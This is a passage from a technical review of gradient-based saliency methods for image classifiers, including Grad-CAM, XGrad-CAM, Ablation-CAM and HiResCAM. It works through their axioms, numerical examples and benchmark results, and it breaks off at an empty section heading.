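Here μ is a map's mean in the window, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If a map is noise, its covariance with any other map is about zero, which makes the second fraction small. A method that produces noisy maps therefore appears very sensitive to randomisation. This favours pixel gradients, which resemble noise in deep networks.

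The SSIM formula that makes pixel gradients look sensitive may also make Grad-CAM look insensitive, for much the same reason. Adebayo and colleagues say Grad-CAM passes, but by SSIM its heatmaps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation. They used windows of 5 by 5 pixels, and a coarse heatmap stretched over a photograph barely varies within 5 pixels. The variances and covariance are then close to zero, so the second fraction is close to C₂/C₂ = 1 whatever the heatmap shows.

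The randomisation also leaves a lot unchanged. If only the last layer of the numerical example is randomised, the feature maps A1 = [4, 0; 0, 0] and A2 = [0, 0; 1, 3] stay the same, and Grad-CAM can only add them up with new weights. Before the ReLU, the top right cell of the heatmap is therefore always 0, and the bottom right is always three times the bottom left. A heatmap that reflects the activations should preserve these patterns, and losing them would not make it better.

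Binder and colleagues prove a more general version for a single neuron with random weights. If one group of inputs has activations at least K times as large as those of another group of the same size, the smaller group rarely contributes more, with a probability of at most about 3% for K = 10. In residual networks, the signal can also skip a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a 34-layer residual network, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar too.

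They conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the network's weights at all, but can't rank methods that do. A lower similarity score is therefore no evidence for or against using internal gradients instead of pixel gradients. Researchers still use the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to a newer kind of classifier.

### Different gradients, same predictions

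In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show that two networks with identical predictions can have completely different saliency maps. The softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding any function g(x) to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. But it also adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each score, which changes the saliency map.

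The argument carries over to internal layers, and Srinivas and Fleuret list Grad-CAM among the methods it affects. Take the numerical example with its two opposite classes, whose scores are 8 and −8. Adding 3 to each of A1's weights in the last layer, for both classes, raises both scores by 12, to 20 and 4. The difference is still 16, so the probabilities are the same. But A1's channel weight rises by 3 for each class, and the Grad-CAM heatmaps change:

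| Class | Original heatmap | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| First | [0, 0; 0.5, 1.5] | [8, 0; 0.5, 1.5] |
| Second | [4, 0; 0, 0] | [16, 0; 0, 0] |

The maximum for the first class moves from the bottom right to the top left, where the maximum for the second class already was. Both networks have the same architecture and make the same predictions for every image. CAM has the same weakness, because it uses the last layer's weights directly.

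This shows only that the problem can occur. Ordinary training doesn't add arbitrary functions to the scores, and the common penalty on large weights discourages a large shared part. A user can also avoid the problem by taking the gradient of the difference between two class scores, where g cancels out. The heatmap then explains why the network favoured one class over the other.

Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why pixel gradients look meaningful if the predictions don't determine them. They suggest that a class score behaves like the logarithm of a probability density that is high for images typical of the class. The gradient would then describe what such images look like rather than how the classifier separates classes.

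To test this, they trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with a penalty that brings the gradients closer to those of the true density. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. The new gradients were better at identifying pixels that could be removed without harming accuracy, and a penalty with the opposite effect on the gradients made them worse at this. The improved gradients even ranked pixels for the standard network better than its own gradients did. That fits the density explanation, but it could also mean that the standard network's gradients are too noisy to rank its pixels well. The experiments covered only pixel gradients, so they don't show whether internal gradients also describe typical members of a class.

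### Gradients where the evidence could have been

Saliency maps are based on the assumption that the pixels with the largest gradients matter most to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this by making two copies of a dataset, one with only the highest-ranked pixels of each image and the other with the same number of the lowest-ranked pixels. They trained a new network on each copy and subtracted the accuracy for the lowest-ranked pixels from the accuracy for the highest-ranked. A positive result supports the assumption, and a random ranking gives zero on average.

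For residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest whenever less than about 40% of the pixels were kept. The opposite was true for adversarially robust networks, which learn from images altered to fool them. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the pixels kept, accuracy with the largest-gradient pixels minus accuracy with the smallest-gradient pixels was roughly −5, 2 and 1 points for three other standard architectures, compared with about 15 for their robust versions.

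The new networks may use different features from the original ones, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image mattered. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines, which carries no information. The networks classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients highlighted only that block.

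The gradient marks where the digit appears in this image and also where it appears in other images, which Shah and colleagues call feature leakage. They prove for a simplified dataset that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have equally large gradients at every position where the signal might occur. The gradients of robust networks marked only the digit. The leaked gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because a digit drawn over the pattern would change the score, but it is a misleading account of what the network used.

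Internal gradients can leak in the same way. With global average pooling, all the derivatives within a map are equal, so the gradient alone gives no information about where the object is. Multiplying the gradient by the activations can remove the leak if the units that respond to digits are inactive over the pattern. Multiplying by pixel values would not remove it, because the pattern, like the digit, is made of bright pixels.

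Grad-CAM has only part of this protection because it averages the derivatives before multiplying by the activations. Derivatives from empty cells therefore still affect the channel weight, as they do for A1 in the numerical example.

### Varying the layer and the rule

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, come closest to testing the central claim for internal gradients. They computed heatmaps at many layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using different rules to combine the gradients and activations. These rules give the following heatmaps at the target layer of the numerical example.

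| Rule | Value of each cell | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient | Largest absolute derivative | [2, 2; 3, 2] |
| Summed gradient | Sum of the derivatives | [3, −3; 1, −3] |
| Gradient times activation | Sum of the products | [8, 0; 3, −3] |
| NormGrad | Length of the gradient vector times length of the activation vector | [8.9, 0; 3.6, 6.7] |
| Selective NormGrad | Length of the vector of positive products | [8, 0; 3, 0] |
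| Grad-CAM | Sum of activations times averaged derivatives, then a ReLU | [0, 0; 0.5, 1.5] |

"There and Back Again: Revisiting Backpropagation Saliency Methods" introduced NormGrad, which ignores the signs of activations and gradients. It therefore gives the bottom right cell a high value even though the activation there lowers the score. The selective version drops negative products of activation and gradient before taking the norm.

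They scored the rules on 4,952 photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, using the original pointing game with a margin of 15 pixels around the object. In the difficult subset, objects of the class in question cover less than a quarter of the image, and at least one other class is present. The table gives each rule's accuracy at its best single layer.

| Rule | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult |
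|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient | 83.9% | 70.3% | 86.6% | 66.4% |
| Summed gradient | 80.0% | 62.9% | 76.8% | 57.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.3% | 67.9% | 75.8% | 53.0% |
| Gradient times activation | 90.2% | 81.9% | 86.4% | 74.5% |
| NormGrad | 84.6% | 72.2% | 81.9% | 64.8% |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4% | 77.0% | 86.0% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3% | 82.3% | 86.6% | 74.0% |

Gradient times activation and Grad-CAM always did best at the last convolutional layer. The largest-gradient method did best at the second of ResNet-50's four blocks and at the fourth or fifth of VGG-16's five blocks. Rebuffi and colleagues state that no method did best at the earliest layer, but their table lists the input as the best layer for guided backpropagation on VGG-16.

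Grad-CAM's performance depends heavily on the choice of layer. On ResNet-50, it did worse at every layer before the last, and at most layers it scored lower than pointing at the centre of the image, which gets 69.6% on all photographs and 42.4% on the difficult ones. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to the way Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map. Units in earlier layers respond to patterns that many classes share, such as fur on both a dog and a cat. A gradient that varies from cell to cell could still separate the two animals, but Grad-CAM replaces it with a single number per map. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations and found that accuracy rose with depth, which supported their explanation.

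They also compared the heatmaps for the most and least probable classes of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With guided backpropagation, the two heatmaps were almost perfectly correlated at every layer. With gradient times activation and Grad-CAM, the correlation was negative, so regions that supported one class tended to count against the other.

### Depth, activations and smoothing

The pointing game measures localization, so these scores can show only that internal gradients are better at finding objects. None of these studies compared the faithfulness of pixel gradients with that of gradient times activation at a late layer.

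The activations account for most of the measurable gain. Summed gradient and gradient times activation both add up signed values, and the only difference is that the second multiplies the gradients by the activations first. This raises accuracy by about 10 points across all photographs and by 17 to 19 points on the difficult ones. Compared with the largest gradient, which is a stronger rule than summed gradient, gradient times activation gains 6 points on ResNet-50 and none on VGG-16 across all photographs, and 12 and 8 points respectively on the difficult ones. Each rule is measured at its own best layer, so some of these differences also come from depth.

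Using a later layer helps less when the gradient is used alone. At ResNet-50's last layer, all the derivatives within a map are equal, so a map of gradients has no highest point. Depth helps mainly because later activations are more specific to particular classes, which makes it more useful to multiply the gradient by them. The improvement therefore can't be divided between depth and multiplication. Earlier layers still contain useful detail. Combining maps from several layers of VGG-16 raised gradient times activation from 74.5% to 77.4% on the difficult photographs, but lowered Grad-CAM from 74.0% to 67.8%.

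Averaging the derivatives over a feature map smooths them but adds almost nothing to the scores. At the last layer of ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and gradient times activation should differ only by the ReLU, and their scores are less than half a point apart. On VGG-16, where the derivatives vary across each feature map, Grad-CAM scores 0.2 points higher on the full set of photographs and 0.5 lower on the difficult ones. The smoothing from a coarse grid and interpolation may matter more. A single stray speck can make a pixel map miss in the pointing game, so blurring the map might close part of the gap, but Rebuffi and colleagues didn't test this separately.

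## XGrad-CAM and its two axioms, 2020

Grad-CAM++ replaced Grad-CAM's average of the gradients with a formula whose derivation doesn't hold. Fu and colleagues returned to the average and asked why it should be the weight of a feature map. The average gives the right weights in networks that end in global average pooling, but Selvaraju and colleagues never derived it for other networks. For XGrad-CAM, short for axiom-based Grad-CAM, Fu and colleagues wrote down two properties that the finished heatmap should have, which they call axioms, and looked for the feature map weights that come closest to satisfying them.

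The use of axioms goes back to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017). They turned to axioms because they could think of no empirical test that separated the faults of a method from those of the model or the altered images. For example, if hiding the highlighted part of an image lowers the score, the heatmap may be right, or the score may have dropped because the network was never trained on images damaged in that way.

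### Conservation and sensitivity

Let y be the class score, αₖ the channel weight of map k, and Sₖ the sum of the map's activations. The map then adds a total of αₖSₖ to the heatmap before the final ReLU. Conservation requires these totals to add up to the class score:

y = Σₖ αₖSₖ

The derivation of Grad-CAM++ begins with the same requirement, for a different score. Sensitivity concerns one map at a time. If y₋ₖ is the score after setting every activation in map k to zero, then for every map

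y − y₋ₖ = αₖSₖ

A map whose removal lowers the score by 8 should therefore contribute a total of 8 to the heatmap.

The name "sensitivity" comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, but their axiom is weaker. They compare an input with a baseline, such as a black image. If the two differ in only one feature and the network's outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero value. A companion axiom requires a value of zero for any feature that the output doesn't depend on. Neither axiom specifies how large a nonzero value must be, whereas Fu and colleagues require the value to equal the drop in score.

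They also apply the sensitivity requirement to whole feature maps. In VGG-16, a map in the last block has 196 cells, and sensitivity fixes only the sum of their values, not how that sum is distributed among the cells.

### Two axioms that can conflict

With 512 feature maps, sensitivity gives one equation for each map's weight, which determines the weight of every map that isn't empty. Conservation adds another equation, and in general no set of weights satisfies all 513.

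Two small functions show why. Suppose each of two feature maps has a single cell, with activations a and b.

| Class score | Activations | Value of the score | Drop when a is removed | Drop when b is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(a, b) | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(a + b, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A ReLU network can compute both min(a, b) and min(a + b, 1), and in both cases conservation requires the score drops from removing each feature separately to add up to 1. For min(a, b), both features are necessary, so removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0 and the drops add up to 2. For min(a + b, 1), either feature is sufficient, so removing only one changes nothing and the drops add up to 0.

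Sundararajan and colleagues discuss min(a, b) with the same numbers. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the change in the input. Here it gives the whole score to a. A rule from economics for sharing costs would give each feature half, and they consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

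Since the axioms can't always hold together, Fu and colleagues add up all the violations and look for weights that make the sum small:

φ = Σₖ |y − y₋ₖ − αₖSₖ| + |y − Σₖ αₖSₖ|

### The score as a sum of products

To find such weights without removing each map in turn, they use an identity for networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs and max-pooling. In a network without biases, as Montavon and colleagues showed, the inputs times their derivatives add up to the score. Fu and colleagues state the result for any target layer and include the biases:

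y = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ Aᵏ(i, j) · ∂y/∂Aᵏ(i, j) + ε

The biases above the target layer contribute the term ε, which is the sum of those biases, each multiplied by the derivative of the score with respect to its unit.

The proof goes down the network one layer at a time. A convolutional or fully connected layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, and the weights are the derivatives. A ReLU that is on copies its input, with a derivative of 1, and one that is off returns 0, with a derivative of 0. Max-pooling copies its largest input. So for every unit in the network

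output = Σ (derivative × input) + bias

where ReLUs and pooling have a bias of zero. This formula holds for the class score, which is an output of the last layer. Each input to that layer is itself an output of the layer below, so the same formula applies to it. Substituting it turns the score into a sum over the lower layer, and by the chain rule the new coefficients are the derivatives of the score with respect to that layer. The biases that each substitution leaves behind collect in ε.

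A network with one activation a and one hidden ReLU shows the pieces:

y = 2 · max(0, 3a − 1) + 1

At a = 2, the score is 11 and its derivative is 6, so gradient times activation is 12. The factor 2 doubles the bias of −1 to −2, and the last bias adds 1, so ε is −1. Adding ε to gradient times activation gives 12 − 1 = 11, which matches the score. Fu and colleagues published a script that runs the same check for any image.

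Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) had already stated the identity with the image as the input, in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, and gave a shorter argument for it. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies the output by t, so f(tx) = t · f(x). Differentiating with respect to t at t = 1 gives x · ∇f(x) = f(x). The same argument covers networks with biases if the biases are treated as additional inputs.

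Srinivas and Fleuret also count the running averages in batch normalization as biases, and find that these are often much larger than the explicit biases. Their method, FullGrad, includes the bias part by making a map from the bias products in each layer and adding these maps to the heatmap.

### Two residual terms, and the weight that remains

The identity also holds after the removal of map k, with new gradients and a new ε. Subtracting the two versions gives the drop in score:

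y − y₋ₖ = Σᵢⱼ Aᵏ(i, j) · ∂y/∂Aᵏ(i, j) + ζₖ

The term ζₖ covers the effects of removing map k on the rest of the network. Some ReLUs in later layers switch on or off, which changes the gradients at the other maps and the contribution of the biases. In the small network above, setting a to 0 turns the hidden ReLU off and lowers the score from 11 to 1. The drop is 10 and the product is 12, so ζ is −2.

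Fu and colleagues couldn't easily choose weights that minimize ε and ζₖ, so they measured how large the terms are. They used 1,000 images and the last spatial layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception v3 and ResNet-101, always for the network's top-ranked class. They divided ε by the class score, and the sum of the absolute values of ζₖ by the sum of the absolute changes in score. Both ratios were small on average in all five networks, so Fu and colleagues dropped both terms.

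They mention two exceptions. In the shallow layers of VGG-16, ε is large. For some individual maps, ζₖ is large compared with the drop in score when the map is removed, although removing these maps usually hardly changes the score. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because Inception v3 and ResNet-101 end in global average pooling and have no ReLU above their last feature maps. This makes ζₖ exactly zero there and leaves ε as only the bias of the last layer, so the useful evidence comes from AlexNet and the two VGG networks.

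Without the two terms, φ is zero if αₖSₖ equals the map's total gradient times activation. Dividing by Sₖ gives the channel weight of XGrad-CAM:

αₖ = Σᵢⱼ (Aᵏ(i, j) / Sₖ) · ∂y/∂Aᵏ(i, j)

XGrad-CAM still averages the gradients, but it weights each cell in proportion to its activation, whereas Grad-CAM weights all cells equally. The gradient in a cell with zero activation therefore has no effect. The change takes two lines in the published code, which also adds 0.000001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a map's activations are all zero.

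The two averages are related by

XGrad-CAM weight = Grad-CAM weight + (covariance of activations and gradients) / (mean activation)

Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM agree when the gradient is the same throughout a map, or when it varies but is no higher or lower, on average, where the map is active. They therefore differ only if the location of a pattern within the map is related to how the score responds to that pattern.

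### The numerical example

The feature maps are A1 = [4, 0; 0, 0] and A2 = [0, 0; 1, 3], with gradients G1 = [2, −2; −2, −2] and G2 = [1, −1; 3, −1]. Both maps have a sum of 4, so the weights are

α₁ = (4 · 2)/4 = 2

α₂ = (1 · 3 + 3 · (−1))/4 = 0

and the heatmap is 2·A1 + 0·A2 = [8, 0; 0, 0].

| | A1 | A2 | Both maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in score when the map is removed | 8 | 0 | |
| Total in the XGrad-CAM heatmap | 8 | 0 | 8 |
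| Total in the Grad-CAM heatmap, before the ReLU | −4 | 2 | −2 |

The class score is 8, so XGrad-CAM satisfies both axioms exactly. It does so because the example has no biases and no ReLUs above the target layer, which makes ε and ζₖ zero. Grad-CAM's values before the ReLU sum to −2 instead of 8, and both of its map totals are wrong. The objective φ is 0 for XGrad-CAM and 12 + 2 + 10 = 24 for Grad-CAM.

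XGrad-CAM also finds the top left cell, which Grad-CAM set to zero. But the true contributions are [8, 0; 3, −3], and XGrad-CAM misses the +3 and −3 from A2, so a viewer of the heatmap would conclude that neither bottom cell matters. A2's weight of zero is correct for the map as a whole, because removing all of it leaves the score at 8. However, removing only its bottom left cell would lower the score to 5, and removing only its bottom right cell would raise it to 11.

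For a second class with the opposite gradients, the weights are −2 and 0, and the map before the ReLU is [−8, 0; 0, 0]. After the ReLU the map is blank, so it again omits the bottom right cell, which supports the second class by 3. A blank map is less misleading than Grad-CAM's [4, 0; 0, 0], which shows the strongest evidence against the class as evidence for it. The displayed values add up to 0 rather than the score of −8, because both axioms apply to the heatmap before the ReLU.

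### Removing each map in turn

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, took the direct route and used no gradients. They set one feature map at a time to zero, run the rest of the network and record how far the class score falls. In the form that Fu and colleagues use, the weight is

αₖ = (y − y₋ₖ) / Sₖ

This is the sensitivity equation solved for αₖ, so Ablation-CAM satisfies that axiom by definition. In the numerical example, it gives the same weights as XGrad-CAM, 8/4 = 2 and 0/4 = 0. The original Ablation-CAM has a different denominator, which Fu and colleagues say is roughly the class score, and it gives more weight to maps with a large total activation.

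Ablation-CAM with the new denominator also minimizes φ exactly. It has no sensitivity violations, so only the gap between the class score and the sum of the drops contributes to φ. Changing the totals αₖsₖ to narrow this gap adds at least as much to the sensitivity violations, so no other weights give a lower φ. XGrad-CAM is therefore a fast approximation to this ablation solution.

The solution isn't always unique, though. For min(a, b) with activations of 1 and 3, Ablation-CAM gives the two maps totals of 1 and 1, and XGrad-CAM gives them 1 and 0. Both have φ = 1, so the axioms provide no reason to choose between them.

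The approximation breaks down when the score is saturated, as in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a)

At a = 2, the score is 1 and the gradient is 0, because the score stops rising once a reaches 1. XGrad-CAM gives the activation a weight of 0, although removing the activation would lower the score from 1 to 0. XGrad-CAM therefore fails even the weaker axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues. Ablation-CAM gives the activation a weight of ½. Desai and Ramaswamy show photographs for which the output for a class is saturated and Grad-CAM's heatmap spreads to objects of other classes.

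*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) makes the same objection to Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM, that their gradients underestimate how much the output depends on a feature. It uses integrated gradients in the weights to correct this. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) also points out that XGrad-CAM isn't guaranteed to avoid the problems of gradients. The size of the problem depends on the network and the layer, and measurements on VGG-16 suggest it is modest at the last layer.

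Ablation is slow. *CF-CAM* (2025) reports that it requires one forward pass for each feature map and one for the intact network, or 513 passes for VGG-16. Fu and colleagues measured 0.735 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 0.021 seconds for XGrad-CAM. The difference hardly matters for a single image, but at those speeds the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet would take about ten hours with ablation and eighteen minutes with XGrad-CAM. According to Eshghi and colleagues, a later version called Ablation-CAM++ saves time by removing feature maps in groups.

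Desai and Ramaswamy tested whether the ablation weights make better heatmaps. They kept the same share of each ImageNet photograph for every method, choosing the pixels with the highest heatmap values, and measured the average drop in the network's confidence, where a smaller drop is better.

| Network and share of pixels kept | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 30% | 38.85% | 43.36% | 60.01% |
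| VGG-16, 50% | 34.45% | 40.28% | 53.29% |
| AlexNet, 20% | 76.38% | 80.65% | 78.16% |
| ResNet-50, 20% | 31.01% | 31.70% | not tested |

Ablation-CAM is ahead of Grad-CAM by four to six points on VGG-16 and AlexNet. Grad-CAM++ does poorly on VGG-16, which contradicts its developers' findings. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute those findings to larger heatmaps, but the developers also reported a lead with equal areas. Fu and colleagues found Grad-CAM++ slightly ahead of Grad-CAM on VGG-16 when they hid equal areas instead of keeping them. Both results are hard to reconcile with Grad-CAM++ trailing Grad-CAM by 17 points, and a difference in the software may be responsible.

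### Where the methods coincide

On ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM are less than a point apart. Fu and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM have the same weights at the last layer of a network with global average pooling, such as ResNet-101 or Inception v3. There, every derivative in map k is wₖ/Z, where wₖ is the map's weight for the class and Z is its number of cells, so Grad-CAM's and XGrad-CAM's averages both equal wₖ/Z. Removing the map lowers the score by wₖFₖ, where Fₖ is the map's mean. Ablation-CAM divides this drop by the sum of the map's activations, ZFₖ, and also gets wₖ/Z. All three heatmaps are therefore the class activation map of Zhou and colleagues, up to a constant factor.

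In Desai and Ramaswamy's tests on ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM gave close but not identical results. Ablation-CAM had the smaller drop in confidence for 40% of the photographs and Grad-CAM for 35%. The difference probably arises because the original Ablation-CAM formula divides by the class score, which gives a weight of wₖFₖ/y and favors maps with a high mean. Desai and Ramaswamy also describe Grad-CAM++ as equivalent to Grad-CAM on these networks, but that is too strong, since Grad-CAM++ discards every negative weight.

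XGrad-CAM can therefore improve on Grad-CAM only at earlier layers or in networks with further nonlinear layers above the last feature maps. Its derivation is weakest at earlier layers, because Fu and colleagues dropped ε as small, which in VGG-16 is true only near the output. The method is thus best suited to the last feature maps of networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16. It offers no improvement over Grad-CAM at the last layer of a standard residual network.

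### Experiments on VGG-16

Fu and colleagues carried out their comparison of the four methods at the last spatial layer of VGG-16, where the methods do differ.

| Method | Class identified correctly | Fall in confidence | Seconds per image | Violation of sensitivity | Violation of conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 70.9% | 46.9% | 0.021 | 0.313 | 0.303 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.8% | 49.4% | 0.022 | far above 1 | far above 1 |
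| Ablation-CAM | 70.0% | 48.4% | 0.735 | 0 | 0.145 |
| XGrad-CAM | 70.2% | 49.1% | 0.021 | 0.085 | 0.051 |

The percentages of correctly identified classes come from the study in which five people looked at 100 photographs with objects of two classes. Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and XGrad-CAM scored within a point of each other, too close to rank with so few participants and photographs. XGrad-CAM appears to be as class-discriminative as Grad-CAM, but no more so. Fu and colleagues showed the heatmaps multiplied by guided backpropagation, which they found adds detail without changing which object is highlighted.

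Fu and colleagues measured the fall in confidence after blending the most highlighted 20% of each photograph's pixels towards the average colour. XGrad-CAM's lead of 2.2 points over Grad-CAM is unlikely to be due to chance with so many photographs, but it is small for an improvement they call significant. They present this as a localization test, although it uses no boxes or outlines and measures only the change in the network's confidence.

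Part of the difference may come from the shape of the heatmaps. Fu and colleagues observe that XGrad-CAM covers more of the object than Grad-CAM does, and the test favors broad heatmaps. Grad-CAM++ had the largest fall, but they still prefer XGrad-CAM because Grad-CAM++ failed the test with two classes and Ablation-CAM takes about 35 times as long.

They also measured how far each method violates the axioms on the validation set. For conservation, they took the absolute difference between the class score and the sum of the heatmap, divided by the score. For sensitivity, they added up the absolute errors over all feature maps and divided by the sum of the absolute drops. A value of 0 means the axiom holds exactly. By these measures, XGrad-CAM violates sensitivity about a quarter as much as Grad-CAM and conservation about a sixth as much.

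XGrad-CAM's map totals are the sums of gradient times activation, so its violations are by definition the residual terms ζₖ and ε that Fu and colleagues had already measured and dropped. These values therefore confirm that the approximation is good at this layer of VGG-16, but they aren't independent evidence for the method. The 0.145 for Ablation-CAM also shows how often feature maps interact as they do in min(a, b), since its map totals are the actual drops, and their sum differs from the class score by about 15% on average.

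Fu and colleagues suggest that violating the axioms may explain why Grad-CAM++ did so badly with two classes. A simpler reason for its enormous violations is that its channel weights are sums over cells instead of averages, which makes its heatmap totals much larger. Dividing such a heatmap by a constant would change both violations without changing the displayed picture. The missing negative weights are a more direct explanation for why Grad-CAM++ highlights objects of the wrong class.

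The same reasoning shows that conservation is a weak constraint. Any heatmap whose total has the same sign as the score can be made to satisfy it by multiplying by a suitable constant, which the rescaling for display then removes. Only sensitivity affects what a viewer sees, because it compares feature maps with one another. But how closely a method satisfies sensitivity doesn't predict its results well. Grad-CAM violates it most among the three class-discriminative methods, yet did as well as the others with two classes. Ablation-CAM satisfies it exactly, yet caused a slightly smaller fall in confidence than XGrad-CAM.

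### Axioms that XGrad-CAM breaks

Fu and colleagues list two further axioms from earlier work and concede that gradient-based CAM methods generally break both. Continuity requires nearly identical images with nearly identical outputs to have nearly identical explanations. Gradients can break it by changing abruptly between such images, a problem called shattered gradients. Implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, requires two networks that produce the same output for every input to have identical explanations, even if they compute that output differently.

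Pixel gradients satisfy implementation invariance because they depend only on the function from image to score. A method that uses an internal layer is not guaranteed to satisfy it, since two equivalent networks can differ in that layer. Fu and colleagues attribute the violation to dependence on the choice of layer.

A change to the numerical example shows the effect. Suppose a second network splits every activation x in A2 into two parts, min(x, 1) and max(0, x − 1), and puts them in separate feature maps:

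B = [0, 0; 1, 1] and C = [0, 0; 0, 2]

The two parts always add up to x. If the last layer gives both new maps the weights that it gave A2, the class score is the same as before for every image. But XGrad-CAM now has weights of 2 for A1, (3 − 1)/2 = 1 for B and −1 for C, and the heatmap before the ReLU changes from [8, 0; 0, 0] to

[8, 0; 1, −1]

Both heatmaps satisfy conservation and sensitivity. Grad-CAM gives the two networks the same heatmap, because B and C have the same average gradient as A2. XGrad-CAM is therefore less stable than Grad-CAM under this change.

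Some later descriptions wrongly credit XGrad-CAM with implementation invariance. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) lists its axioms as sensitivity, implementation invariance and "graduality", but the two axioms are sensitivity and conservation. A reader who relied on the survey might expect two equivalent classifiers of medical images to receive the same heatmap.

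Reasonable axioms can exclude one another, although Fu and colleagues describe axioms as self-evident. Srinivas and Fleuret prove this for two axioms, completeness and weak dependence. Completeness, a looser form of conservation, requires that the score can be recovered from the heatmap and the input. Weak dependence requires the heatmap to remain constant while the input stays in a region where the network is linear. In such a region the score is w · x + b, and a map with one value per input feature can't hold both the weights and the bias. No heatmap therefore satisfies both axioms for every piecewise linear network.

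Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that this can make it rank inputs differently at two points where the function has the same formula. Their example function equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives x₁ and x₂ values of 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4), although the function is 3x₁ + x₂ at both points.

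### Correct totals and wrong positions

A heatmap can satisfy conservation and sensitivity without being faithful at each position. The identity behind XGrad-CAM has a separate product of activation and gradient for every cell. XGrad-CAM sums these products within each feature map, then spreads the total over the map in proportion to the activations. This can change the values at individual positions, but it preserves the totals, and the axioms constrain only those.

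Suppose the gradient at the bottom right of A2 were −0.5 instead of −1. The true contributions of the map would be 3 at the bottom left and −1.5 at the bottom right, with a total of 1.5. XGrad-CAM's weight would be 1.5/4 = 0.375, and A2 would add

[0, 0; 0.375, 1.125]

to the heatmap. Both axioms still hold exactly. Yet the cell that lowers the score by 1.5 now has three times the value of the cell that raises it by 3.

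Like any method that gives each channel a single weight, XGrad-CAM gets the positions right only if the gradient is the same in all the active cells of a map. Fu and colleagues accepted this limit by considering only weighted sums of feature maps. Their general definition of sensitivity refers to single features, and applying it to single cells would require the 3 and the −1.5 to appear in the heatmap. Gradient times activation, which Draelos and Carin use in HiResCAM, meets this stricter requirement in the numerical example.

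XGrad-CAM's violations on VGG-16, 0.085 and 0.051, depend only on the total of the contributions in each feature map, however they are distributed over its cells. The measurements therefore can't show how often contributions of opposite sign cancel within a map.

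## Objections to averaging gradients over a feature map, 2020 to 2026

Grad-CAM multiplies every cell of a feature map by the same channel weight. Draelos and Carin object that this can only scale the map as a whole, reversing every sign if the weight is negative. The gradient may indicate that one cell should count double and another against the class, but averaging discards this information. Grad-CAM can therefore highlight places that did nothing to raise the score.

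### One weight for each cell

Their alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds up the products over the feature maps:

HiResCAM(i, j) = Σₖ Aᵏ(i, j) · ∂y/∂Aᵏ(i, j)

This is gradient times activation at the target layer. In the numerical example, it returns the true contributions, [8, 0; 3, −3]. A ReLU then removes the −3 for display, as in Grad-CAM.

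HiResCAM comes with a guarantee for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps: every cell it highlights raised the class score. The proof is short. Let wᵏ(i, j) be the weight that the last layer gives to the activation Aᵏ(i, j), and b its bias. The score is

y = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wᵏ(i, j) · Aᵏ(i, j) + b

The derivative of the score with respect to each activation is that activation's weight, so the HiResCAM value of a cell is exactly that cell's contribution to the score.

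HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers. Like XGrad-CAM, HiResCAM fails on the saturated score y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a) at a = 2, where it assigns the activation a value of 0. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method with a comparable guarantee for every architecture and layer. For sensitive applications, they recommend choosing a network with one fully connected layer and explaining it with HiResCAM, or with CAM if the network uses global average pooling.

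Even where the guarantee holds, each value is a sum over feature maps, so opposing contributions can cancel. If one feature map contributes 5 in a cell and another contributes −5, the cell is blank.

### Measurements on PASCAL VOC 2012

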